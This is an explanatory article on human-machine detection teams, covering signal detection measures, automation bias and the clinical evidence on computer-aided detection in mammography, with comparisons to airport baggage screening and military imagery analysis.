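# Computer-aided detection in mammography and baggage screening as evidence on human-machine detection teams

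## What is a human-machine detection team, and how is its accuracy measured?

A human-machine detection team is a person and an automatic detector that examine the same images and together produce one decision on whether each image contains a target, such as a tumour, a bomb or a missile launcher. In medicine, the best-known form is computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on an image and leaves the decision to the person reading it. Vendors have sold CAD for mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening, since 1998. Airports use detectors that draw a frame around possible explosives in the X-ray image of a bag. Armed forces now use comparable software on satellite and drone imagery, but most of the public evidence on how people perform with such software comes from hospitals and airports, where researchers have measured it for more than two decades.

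The team's accuracy needs to be measured as a whole, because a detector tuned to do well alone does not always help its user most. Sorkin and Woods derived this point in 1985 for a person monitoring a system with a computer's help, according to *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues on the benefits and risks of CAD.

### Three jobs

A screening mammogram usually consists of two X-ray views of each breast. The reader, in most cases a radiologist, looks for masses, specks of calcium and differences between the two sides, often with an earlier mammogram for comparison. In the typical CAD procedure that Alberdi and colleagues describe, the reader first interprets the images as usual, then switches on the CAD marks, checks whether they point to anything overlooked, and revises the assessment if necessary. After a positive call, the woman is recalled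 for further tests, which may include a biopsy. If she has no cancer, the worry and any biopsy were unnecessary. Cancers are rare, occurring in about 0.3% of screening mammograms according to *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013).

At an airport checkpoint, a screener looks at an X-ray image of each cabin bag and decides within seconds whether the bag is harmless. Prohibited items include guns, knives and home-made bombs, and many objects look quite different in an X-ray image than they do to the naked eye. Machine help, where the screener has it, is usually an explosives detection system, which frames areas that might contain explosive material but does not detect guns or knives. A positive call sends the bag to secondary search, so a false alarm causes a delay. In secondary search, staff typically test the bag for traces of explosives and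 search it by hand (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019, *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*).

An imagery analyst interprets pictures from satellites, aircraft or drones for military or intelligence use. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, described two versions of the task to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. In warning, the analyst looks for a departure from what is normal at a place. In targeting, the analyst must distinguish an enemy object from everything that resembles it. Other countries hide these objects, and Whitworth put the size of a typical one at about two hundredths of a percent of the field of view. (This is the target's size within an image, not the share of images that contain a target.) Pierson (2026), the agency's former director for analysis,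 writes in *Sensing the Threat* that much of the searching is still manual. Where analysts have a detector, as in the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, the software puts a box around a possible target and people review the label.

A positive call can lead to a wider range of actions in military work than in the other two jobs. It may prompt a warning to commanders, a search for confirmation in other sources, or an attack. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which a user selects a detected object, compares the weapons available nearby and orders the strike in the same program. The purpose also changes what counts as a correct call. Pierson notes that for analysis it is often enough to know that an object is a tank, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. A detector can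 therefore have a high hit rate for tanks in general but a low one for the specific model being targeted.

### The measures

When an image contains a target, a yes is a hit and a no is a miss. When it doesn't, a yes is a false alarm and a no is a correct rejection. Most accuracy measures are ratios of these four counts.

Sensitivity, which airport researchers call the hit rate, is the share of images with a target that get a yes. Specificity is the share of images without a target that get a no, so a specificity of 90% means a false alarm rate of 10%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of yeses that are correct. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all images that contain a target. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, reports that early detections from Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System, were wrong more than half the time. That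 means the PPV was below 50%, but one would need the hit rate to know how many people and vehicles the software failed to detect.

Hit rates are hard to compare on their own, because anyone can raise theirs by saying yes more often. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistical decision theory, deals with this by separating ability from readiness to say yes. It treats the inspection of an image as ending in a single quantity of evidence. Images with a target yield more evidence on average than images without one, but the two distributions overlap. The observer says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold, the decision criterion. The distance between the averages of the two distributions, in units of their standard deviation, is d′ (d-prime):

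d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56. If its makers require more evidence before it raises an alarm, so that the false alarm rate drops to 1% while d′ stays at 2.56, the hit rate falls to about 59%. The detector then misses about four times as many targets, even though its ability to separate targets from non-targets hasn't changed.

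The formula assumes that evidence varies as much among images with a target as among images without one. That is doubtful for baggage, where some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 professional screeners inspect simulated bags, once with their normal criterion and once under an instruction to say yes more readily. Their d′ fell under the looser instruction, even though eye tracking pointed to a change in how they decided and not in how they searched. A related measure allows for the unequal spread:

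d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

In this formula, s is the standard deviation for images without a target divided by that for images with one. With s set at 0.6, the screeners' d<sub>a</sub> stayed constant. A second experiment with 124 officers gave an estimate of 0.5 for s, and the researchers recommend reporting d<sub>a</sub> with s at 0.5 alongside d′ when fuller data are missing. The choice of measure matters for any comparison of people with and without a machine, because if the machine makes them more willing to report a target, their d′ can drop even though they are no worse at telling bombs from harmless items.

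People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a meta-analysis of 29 publications, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found no reliable change in d′ and attribute the extra misses to a stricter criterion.

### Ten thousand images

The rarity of targets also affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. For example, the detector with the 90% hit rate and the 10% false alarm rate might examine 10,000 images, of which 50 hold a target (a prevalence of 0.5%).

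| | Target | No target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 995 | 1,040 |
| No alarm | 5 | 8,955 | 8,960 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The detector finds 45 of the 50 targets, but it also raises false alarms on 995 of the 9,950 images without a target (10%). Only 45 of its 1,040 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 4%. Of the 8,960 images without an alarm, only 5 contain a target, fewer than one in 1,700.

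Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not show most of this. The detector in the invented example is right on 9,000 of the 10,000 images, so its accuracy is 90%. A device that never raised an alarm would be 99.5% accurate but find nothing. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an airport experiment with the same problem. The simulated explosives detector had a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9%, and 4.2% of the images contained explosives. Its accuracy was 90%, which the paper describes as reliable. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored almost 96%. At these rates, only about 27% of the simulated detector's alarms are true.

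PPV changes with prevalence even when the detector stays the same. If half of the 10,000 images held a target, the same machine would produce 4,500 true alarms and 500 false ones, a PPV of 90%. Many laboratory tests use roughly this mix, because an experiment with three cancers per thousand images would need an enormous number of normal images. People who get to know a detector on a test set may therefore find its alarms less reliable at work. At the original prevalence, a stricter setting with a 1% false alarm rate would give roughly 30 true alarms and 100 false ones, raising the PPV to only 23%, and the detector would miss 20 targets instead of 5.

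A person who works with the original detector every day would be right 995 times out of 1,040 if they dismissed every alarm without looking, and 8,955 times out of 8,960 if they passed every image that did not trigger an alarm. Experience makes both habits look sensible, but a person with both would find no targets. The mistake in dismissing the alarms is easy to overlook because a 4% chance of a target seems negligible, even though it is nearly nine times the chance before the alarm.

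How informative an alarm is, compared with no alarm, depends on how readily the detector gives alarms. In the example, an alarm multiplies the odds of a target by nine, and no alarm divides them by nine. By contrast, one study of the market-leading CAD system of its day counted an average of 2.06 marks per case, so readers saw marks constantly, mostly on healthy tissue. Alberdi and colleagues argue that when marks are this common, their absence can be more informative than their presence, and that this may tempt readers to pay less attention to unmarked mammograms.

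### Compliance, reliance, automation bias and miscues

Compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means treating the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is there. Experimenters measure both as percentages. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) defines compliance as the share of images with an alarm to which the person answers "target", and reliance as the share of images without an alarm to which the person answers "no target". Both percentages include right and wrong answers, so a high value is not good in itself. A flawless analyst going through the 10,000 images would show a compliance of about 4% and a reliance of 99.9%. Low compliance is a problem only when the dismissed alarms include true ones, which researchers call a cry-wolf effect.

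Automation bias is the tendency to follow machine output, including the absence of a mark, instead of relying on one's own search and judgement. It can produce errors of commission, such as recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark, and errors of omission, such as passing a cancer because the software did not mark it. The literature does not use the term consistently. Huegli and colleagues describe automation bias as a mental shortcut that replaces informed decision making, while Alberdi and colleagues reserve the term for situations in which people make more errors with the machine than without it. A mediocre reader who relies heavily on an excellent detector takes the shortcut but may still do better than when working alone. To show harm in the stricter sense, an experiment must compare aided and unaided work on the same images or on equally difficult ones.

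A miscue is an alarm or mark in the wrong place on an image that has a target elsewhere. For example, an explosives detector might frame a harmless object in a bag that also contains a knife. Miscues complicate scoring as well as the search, because most studies record only whether the person judged that the image contained a target. If a radiologist recalls a woman because of a harmless shadow and overlooks the tumour beside it, the recall is still scored as a hit. Alberdi and colleagues checked how often this happened in 5,839 written reports by 50 readers on 59 cancer cases. About 13.5% of the recalls were based on features that were not cancer, whether or not the readers had used CAD. The usual hit rate therefore overstates how often readers saw the tumour, although the further tests that follow a recall may still find it.

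### Ways of dividing the work

The harm these habits can do depends on who examines which images and who can overrule whom. Under the strictest arrangement, called automated decision, screeners cannot dismiss the machine's alarms. Some airports use it for explosives, sending every bag that triggers an alarm straight to secondary search. Applied to the 10,000 images, this would ensure a closer look at no fewer than 45 of the 50 targets, however tired or sceptical the screener was, but it would also cause at least 995 fruitless searches. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that current multi-view explosives detectors have hit rates of 75–90% and false alarm rates of 6–20%, so a checkpoint using automated decision should expect to search between 60 and 200 of every 1,000 harmless bags. Some countries avoid that burden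 by letting screeners dismiss alarms.

Triage uses the machine's score to decide how much human attention an image gets. In its extreme form, people look only at the images with an alarm. This cuts the workload in the example from 10,000 images to 1,040, but the team can never find more than 45 of the 50 targets, because no analyst will see the other five. Milder versions give low-scoring images one reader instead of two, or a quick look instead of a long one. Triage appeals to military users because they have so much imagery to review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Pierson wants machine-first detection to become the default for American analysts, with manual scanning as an exception that someone has to justify. Finding up to 45 of the 50 targets is a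 large gain for imagery that nobody would otherwise have looked at, but it could be a loss for a site that a good analyst already watches closely.

In a third arrangement, the person sees the marks from the start and makes the final decision. In airports, where this is called on-screen alarm resolution, the frame is already on the image when the screener begins to search, and the screener decides whether the alarm is true. The mark may be a direct cue, which shows the location of the suspected object, or an indirect cue, which shows only that something in the bag set off the detector. The screener can dismiss all 45 true alarms or find all five targets that the detector missed, so the detector's hit rate sets no minimum or maximum for the team's. The result depends entirely on compliance, reliance and the screener's own ability to spot targets.

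In mammography, CAD was meant to show its marks only after the reader had searched unaided. If the reader follows the rule that a mark may add a recall but its absence may never cancel one, the team should find every cancer the reader would have found alone, plus any the marks help the reader notice, though with some extra false recalls. That reasoning holds only if the first search is as careful as it would have been without CAD. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that it may not be, because a reader who is unsure about a shadow, and would have recalled the woman if working alone, may provisionally dismiss it knowing that the software is about to offer a second opinion.

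## Did computer-aided detection make mammogram reading more accurate?

In ordinary American clinics, CAD did not make mammogram reading more accurate. In the two largest studies, which together cover more than two million mammograms, detection of invasive cancer did not increase when radiologists had the software. Some other studies favoured CAD. Much of the disagreement arises because some studies compared CAD with a radiologist working alone and others compared it with a pair of radiologists.

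### How CAD became routine

The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998, after promising tests on selected sets of images. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that radiologists used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Congress voted that year to require Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, to cover CAD, and Medicare raised its payment in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Lehman and colleagues put the cost at more than $400 million a year, with Medicare paying roughly $7 per examination and many private insurers over $20.

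CAD also spread for reasons besides money. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) quotes an editorial by Donald Berry of the MD Anderson Cancer Center, who pointed out that manufacturers built CAD into their digital mammography machines. Berry also thought that the marks reassured readers, perhaps wrongly, and that radiologists could cite them in defence against malpractice suits. None of these reasons depends on the software finding more cancers, so its popularity is poor evidence that it did.

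### The same radiologist before and after the marks

In the early clinical studies, radiologists recorded one interpretation before they switched on the CAD marks and another immediately afterwards. Freer and Ulissey (2001) used this design with 12,860 screening mammograms at a community breast centre in Texas. With the marks, the radiologists found 19.5% more cancers. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, or about 150 more women. The share of biopsies that found cancer stayed at 38%, and the share of cancers caught at an early stage rose from 73% to 78%.

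That result is as good as anyone could reasonably have hoped for, but it rests on few cases. Cancer is so rare among women screened that a gain of a fifth in a series this size amounts to fewer than a dozen women.

Because the same person reads the same images both times, differences between patients or radiologists cannot explain the gain. But the study includes no readings by radiologists who expected to work alone. If radiologists search less carefully when they know that marks are coming, as Alberdi and colleagues suspect, the first reading is worse than a true unaided reading, and the measured gain includes cancers they would have found without CAD. Suppose a radiologist working alone would find 45 of 50 cancers, but finds only 41 on the first reading because CAD marks will follow. If the marks then lead the radiologist to the other four, the study records a gain of almost 10%, although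 patients are no better off than they would have been without CAD. The study's design could not have detected this effect, and nobody has shown that it occurred in Texas.

### CAD in ordinary clinics

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues instead studied CAD in routine clinical use. Their first study, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007, covered 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington State. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, the PPV of a positive reading fell from 4.1% to 3.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.32). The number of cancers found per thousand mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

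The US National Institutes of Health, which helped fund the study, summarised it in a release, *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). According to the release, clinics recalled 32% more women after they got CAD. For every additional woman diagnosed with cancer because of CAD, radiologists would recall 156 healthy women, and 14 women would have an unnecessary biopsy. This estimate assumes that the rise in sensitivity was real, but it may have been due to chance, in which case the extra recalls found no additional cancers.

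The results at the seven facilities look mostly like a change in the decision criterion. Their sensitivity and specificity imply a d′ of 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 after it, so the radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy tissue about as well as before, but called women back more readily. Fenton's group nevertheless concluded that CAD reduced accuracy, because the area under the ROC curve was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without (p = 0.005). This area is the probability that a reader will rate a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. However, the comparison also includes the 36 facilities that never used CAD, which had different patients and radiologists, and it depends on statistical adjustment for those differences.

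The paper caused an uproar among radiologists, and Ridley (2007) collected their objections in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in Rochester, New York, noted that the CAD users had less experience with mammography and were still learning to respond to the marks. Others objected to how the paper treated ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), a growth of abnormal cells that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. DCIS made up 28.1% of the cancers found before CAD was introduced and 37.4% of those found afterwards. Stephen Feig of the University of California, Irvine, took this as a shift towards earlier detection, because Feig thought most DCIS found on mammograms would become invasive. Fenton replied that many of these growths may develop too slowly to be noticed in a woman's lifetime, and that ordinary mammograms might catch others at an early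 invasive stage.

Part of the problem was the small number of mammograms read with CAD. Yee (2008), in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, notes that radiologists had used CAD for only 7% of the mammograms in Fenton's data. Just 156 of the women whose mammograms were read with CAD had cancer. Fenton's group estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, to measure CAD's effect on sensitivity well.

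Fenton, Abraham and colleagues followed up with a larger study, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), which analysed over 1.6 million film mammograms taken between 1998 and 2006 at 90 facilities in seven states. Twenty-five of the facilities adopted CAD and used it for an average of 27.5 months during the study period. The mammograms read with CAD included those of 1,013 women with cancer, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for physicians.

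Specificity still fell at the facilities that adopted CAD, but by much less, from 91.9% to 91.4%, and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. After adjustment for the women's age, breast density and other factors, the odds ratio for sensitivity was 1.06, where 1 means no difference and higher values favour CAD. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.84 to 1.33, so the data are consistent with a modest gain or a modest loss. For invasive cancer alone, the odds ratio was 0.96. The invasive cancers were not smaller, at an earlier stage or less likely to have reached the lymph nodes when radiologists had CAD.

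Both of Fenton's studies used film, which clinics had to scan before the software could analyse it. Lehman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 625,625 digital mammograms, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for 495,818 of the mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with and 91.4% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand mammograms either way.

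The equal detection rates are the most useful result in the paper because they limit how much CAD could have helped. After adjustment, the odds ratio for finding a cancer was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.15. That range is consistent with a gain of a few per cent, but not with one as large as the 19.5% in Texas.

The one exception is DCIS, which radiologists found in 1.2 of every thousand mammograms with CAD and 0.9 without, a difference that just reached statistical significance. Both of Fenton's analyses also found more DCIS with CAD, but those differences were not statistically significant. Together, the three results make it fairly likely that CAD led radiologists to find more DCIS. Whether that helped the women depends on how many of the growths would have become dangerous, which none of these studies measured.

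### CAD in place of a second reader

CAD looks better in studies where it replaces a person. In the United Kingdom, two people normally read every screening mammogram, which is expensive and hard to staff. CAD that let one reader do the work of two would be valuable even if two readers were still slightly more accurate.

Charlotte Radiology, a practice in North Carolina, switched from double reading to single reading with CAD in 2003. Gromet (2008), in *Comparison of Computer-Aided Detection to Double Reading of Screening Mammograms*, reviewed 231,221 mammograms from before and after the switch. The same nine radiologists did the first readings before the switch and the single readings after it.

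| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two readers | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 |
| Both readers | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 |
| One reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |

Sensitivity with CAD was nine points higher than the first reader's, which seems to support Gromet's conclusion that CAD improves the performance of a single reader. But the number of cancers found per thousand women rose by only 2%, from 4.12 to 4.20, which is hard to reconcile with such a large gain in sensitivity.

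CAD's nine-point advantage comes partly from a stricter definition of a miss in the double-reading years, when a cancer that only the second reader spotted counted against the first. In the CAD years there was no second reader, so such a cancer counted as a miss only if a doctor diagnosed it within the year for some other reason. If it stayed hidden until the next screening round, the negative reading counted as correct. If none of the second readers' extra finds would otherwise have come to light within a year, the first readers would have scored about 87% under the CAD-era rule, and CAD's advantage would shrink to three points. The true advantage is probably between three and nine points, and other changes between the two periods may account for part of it.

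The English trial is better evidence. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, enrolled 31,057 women at three screening centres. For 28 of every 30 women, the mammograms were read both by two readers and by a single reader with CAD. The rest were randomly assigned to one method or the other. The main results come from the women whose mammograms were read both ways, 227 of whom had cancer. Two readers found 199 of the cancers and one reader with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% for two readers and 3.9% for one with CAD, about five more women called back per thousand.

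Although the two methods found nearly the same number of cancers, each helped radiologists find some that the other missed, according to a follow-up analysis reported by Cardiovascular Business in *Mammo CAD, double reading each have advantages*. The totals allow for at most 29 cancers that only the pair found and at most 28 that only the reader with CAD found.

The trial did not directly test whether CAD improves a reader, because it had no group in which one reader worked without CAD. Cardiovascular Business reports that double reading finds 4% to 13% more cancers than single reading. If that held at the three English centres, one unaided reader would have found between 176 and 191 of the cancers, and CAD would have added between 7 and 22. This indirect estimate is respectable evidence for CAD, but its baseline comes from other studies, and it would overstate CAD's benefit if the trial's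 pairs of readers performed below the usual standard.

In *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, Taylor and Potts pooled the clinical studies available by 2008, with ten comparisons of single reading with and without CAD and seventeen of double against single reading. The confidence interval for CAD's odds ratio was 0.96 to 1.13 for cancer detection and 1.09 to 1.12 for recall. At a clinic that recalls 10% of women, an odds ratio of 1.10 would mean about nine more recalls per thousand women. Double reading with arbitration did better on both measures, with intervals of 1.02 to 1.15 for detection and 0.92 to 0.96 for recall.

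The journal article concludes only that the evidence for double reading with arbitration is stronger. Taylor and Potts (2008) go further in a conference version of the same work, *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, where they see "strong grounds" for preferring double reading with arbitration. They are right about recall, but the two intervals for detection overlap almost completely, so the figures do not show that a second person finds more cancers than CAD does. The effects on recall also varied greatly between studies, so CAD's effect on recall is less certain than its very narrow interval suggests. Meredith Noble, who reviewed the evidence for the ECRI Institute, a nonprofit that assesses medical technology, was more favourable to CAD. According to *Software for mammography could help find more cancer* in the Spokane Journal of Business,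 Noble concluded that CAD catches some cancers that a single radiologist would miss, but that it may also lead to more biopsies in healthy women.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What CAD readings were compared with | Cancers found, without and with CAD | Recall rate, without and with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freer and Ulissey | The same radiologist's first look | 19.5% more with CAD | 6.5%, 7.7% |
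| Fenton and colleagues, 2007 | The same facilities before CAD | 4.15, 4.20 per 1,000 | 10.1%, 13.2% |
| Fenton and colleagues, 2011 | Facilities before CAD or without it | Odds ratio 1.01 | 8.4%, 8.9% (adopters only) |
| Lehman and colleagues | Other women's mammograms in the same years | 4.1, 4.1 per 1,000 | 9.1%, 8.7% |
| Gromet | The first of two readers in earlier years | 4.12, 4.20 per 1,000 | 10.2%, 10.6% |
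| Gilbert and colleagues | Two readers of the same mammograms | 199, 198 of 227 | 3.4%, 3.9% |

The Texas study is the outlier on cancer detection, and it is the only one in the table in which the unaided reading came from someone about to see the marks, which may explain its result. A more charitable explanation is that the radiologists in Texas used CAD properly. They had to finish and record their own reading first, whereas nobody checks this in a busy clinic. Fenton told Yee in 2011 that doctors in daily practice may not use the software effectively. If so, CAD could have improved detection when used as directed but not in ordinary practice. Both explanations could be partly true, and the published comparisons cannot separate them.

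Inexperience with CAD was a popular explanation in 2007. According to Yee's report on Gromet's results, the nine radiologists in Charlotte had read an average of 13,201 mammograms with CAD, compared with 821 for the readers in Fenton's first study. But Fenton told Ridley that leaving out the first three months of CAD use had made no real difference, and that there was no sign of the effects fading over time. Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with CAD and still found no benefit. Learning may explain why the extra recalls became rarer from one study to the next, since radiologists had more time to get used to false marks, but it doesn't explain why they failed to find more cancers.

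Old technology does not explain the difference either. Scanning a film can add noise, as Fenton's group acknowledged in MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011), but Gromet's radiologists and the English readers also worked with film. Charlotte also used the same brand of software as the seven facilities in Fenton's first study, though not necessarily the same version. Lehman's group later studied digital images, and the results for CAD were no better.

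A more serious problem is that clinics decided for themselves whether to buy CAD, and those that did were not typical. In Fenton's first study, the seven adopters had been recalling 10.1% of women before CAD, while the facilities that never adopted it recalled 11.2%. Some of the adopters' later rise to 13.2% may therefore have been a drift back towards the average, but not all of it, because it took them past the others. In Lehman's data, 73% of the women whose radiologists used CAD had had their last mammogram about a year before, compared with 58% of the others. A cancer that has had longer to grow is easier to see, so the researchers adjusted for the time since the last mammogram, but they could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

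Changes over time can also be mistaken for effects of CAD. Yee's 2011 article reports that in Fenton's second study, the raw number of cancers found per thousand mammograms fell from 3.6 to 3.2 after clinics installed CAD. Adjusting for the year, hormone therapy use and other factors eliminated the difference. Gromet's before-and-after comparison included no clinics without CAD, which could have revealed such a trend.

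### An objection to the negative studies

Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer from Clinical Mammographic Screening*, argues that the way Fenton's studies measured sensitivity biased them against CAD. The same problem made CAD look better in Charlotte. Some cancers are visible to the software but not to an unaided radiologist, and are not found until a later screening round. When a clinic without CAD misses one of these, the one-year follow-up ends before the cancer is diagnosed, and the miss counts as a correct negative.

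Levman gives the example of a screening centre that finds 800 cancers a year, while another 200 women are diagnosed within a year of a negative mammogram. Its measured sensitivity is 80% (800 of 1,000). With CAD, the centre finds 100 more cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected until a later screening round, and its measured sensitivity becomes 81.8% (900 of 1,100). The centre finds 12.5% more cancers, but measured sensitivity rises by less than two points because those 100 cancers were not counted as misses before CAD. Counting them would have put sensitivity before CAD at 72.7% (800 of 1,100).

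The arithmetic is right, and it means that small differences in sensitivity between groups of different women are weak evidence. But it does not explain why the studies found little or no gain from CAD, because an extra 100 cancers would still raise the number found. Levman recommends using that number as the measure for the first year or round of screening with a new technology. The seven facilities in Fenton's first study had used CAD for 18 months on average, so most of their CAD readings should have come from the period when a gain would be visible, but the detection rate rose by about 1%. That study was too small to rule out Levman's 12.5%, but the much larger one in 2011 showed no sign of a gain either.

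Levman also replies that once CAD has found the hidden cancers in its first round, fewer are left to find, and the detection rate may fall back even though the software still works. If so, radiologists would be finding cancers sooner, so tumours should be smaller and fewer women should have an interval cancer, one diagnosed between screening rounds after a negative mammogram. Fenton's second study showed no improvement in tumour size or stage. In Lehman's data, interval cancers were slightly more common with CAD, at 0.76 per thousand mammograms compared with 0.62 without it. A substantial benefit therefore seems unlikely, unless it consists of detecting the additional DCIS.

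### Did CAD do harm?

The evidence that CAD harmed women by causing false alarms is good for the early years but weak for later ones. Specificity fell by three percentage points in Fenton's first study and by half a point in the second, and Lehman's group found no loss. Better software, more practice or differences between the clinics could each explain the improvement. A clinic that had just installed CAD around 2000 ran a real risk of more needless recalls, but there is no evidence in the digital data that such an increase was permanent.

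More worryingly, CAD may have made radiologists miss cancers. The main evidence comes from 107 radiologists in Lehman's study who read some mammograms with CAD and others without, often because they worked at more than one site. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Comparing radiologists with themselves rules out the explanation that weaker readers were the ones using CAD. Specificity was about one percentage point higher with CAD, so a stricter criterion may explain part of the drop in sensitivity, but d′ also fell, from about 2.5 to 2.3.

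These radiologists read 337,572 mammograms with CAD but only 45,990 without it. If cancer was as common in the smaller group as among all mammograms read without CAD, that group contained about 225 cancers, of which the radiologists missed roughly 24. At the sensitivity they had with CAD, they would have missed about 38. The finding therefore rests on a difference of about 14 missed cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just below 1. The same radiologists read both sets of mammograms, but the patients were different, and clinics with CAD may have differed from those without it in other ways. Lehman and colleagues also raise the possibility that radiologists used CAD for the harder images. They call the result a subgroup finding that readers should treat with caution.

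Accuracy was also higher without CAD in their ROC analysis, with an area under the curve of 0.88 compared with 0.84. This analysis covered the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram with cancer, so it uses many of the same readings and is not independent confirmation. Across the whole study, the adjusted odds ratio for sensitivity was 0.81, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.10. The estimate suggests harm, but the interval is also compatible with no effect or a small benefit. For interval cancers, the range runs from 13% lower odds with CAD to 50% higher.

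I don't think this shows that CAD caused radiologists to miss cancers in routine practice, but nobody has ruled it out. Lehman and colleagues could object to the extra payments without settling that question. Insurers were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on software that was supposed to find more cancers, and the lack of a measurable benefit was reason enough to stop paying extra for it.

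## Why can a capable detector add nothing to a capable reader?

A detector can find most targets and still be little help to the person using it. It may mostly find targets the person would have found anyway, its false marks may far outnumber its useful ones, and the person may give its output too much or too little weight. These problems can occur together, and comparing hit rates with and without the machine does not show which are present.

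A detector can change a reader's decisions without improving the result. In a made-up example, a reader working alone finds 80 of 100 targets, and the detector also marks 80, but not the same 80.

| | Detector marks it | Detector does not mark it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader alone finds it | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Reader alone misses it | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The reader accepts only two of the eight marks on overlooked targets and drops two of the eight targets that the detector did not mark, so the total is still 80. The team would find 88 if the reader accepted every correct mark and kept every target found alone. Researchers who looked only at the hit rate might conclude that the reader had ignored the machine. If they then urged the reader to trust it more, the reader might accept more useful marks but also drop more unmarked targets.

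### Thousands of false marks

Lehman and colleagues, who found no benefit from CAD in American clinics, also worked out what radiologists would have to do to benefit from it. They assumed a 20% gain in sensitivity, the most optimistic view of CAD. Radiologists who find four or five cancers per thousand women without CAD would then find about one more with it. They would also have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for the same women.

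If a radiologist accepted one false mark in a hundred, and each accepted mark was on a different woman who would otherwise have been cleared, the radiologist would recall 20 to 40 more women per thousand. Radiologists in the study recalled about 90 women per thousand in total. To limit the extra recalls to two to four per thousand, a radiologist would have to dismiss 99.9% of the false marks and still accept a mark that shows a real cancer.

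The ratio does no harm when the useful mark stands out from the rest, as it may when the radiologist never looked at the tumour and one glance at the marked spot is enough. But if the radiologist has already examined the spot and judged it harmless, the only new evidence is a mark from a program that is wrong thousands of times for every extra cancer. Dismissing the mark is then reasonable, even when it turns out to be a mistake. The reader in the invented example could reject six of eight useful marks without being careless.

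### Targets that are hard for both

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed CAD the way engineers analyse a backup system. They worked at City University in London, in a centre for software reliability. A backup is useful only if it works when the main component fails, so what matters is how the detector does on the cancers that readers miss. If the reader and the detector search separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is

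P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the cancers that are hard for the reader tend to be hard for the detector too, and zero if the two miss cancers independently. In the invented example, independent errors would leave four targets that both miss (20% of 20%). The table has 12, so the covariance is 0.08. With independent errors, the detector would have marked 16 of the reader's 20 misses instead of 8. Shared errors therefore halve the number of misses the detector could help the reader correct, even if the reader acts on every correct mark.

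A positive covariance is likely in mammography because the reader and the software examine the same image. If dense tissue hides a tumour, the image gives both little evidence of it.

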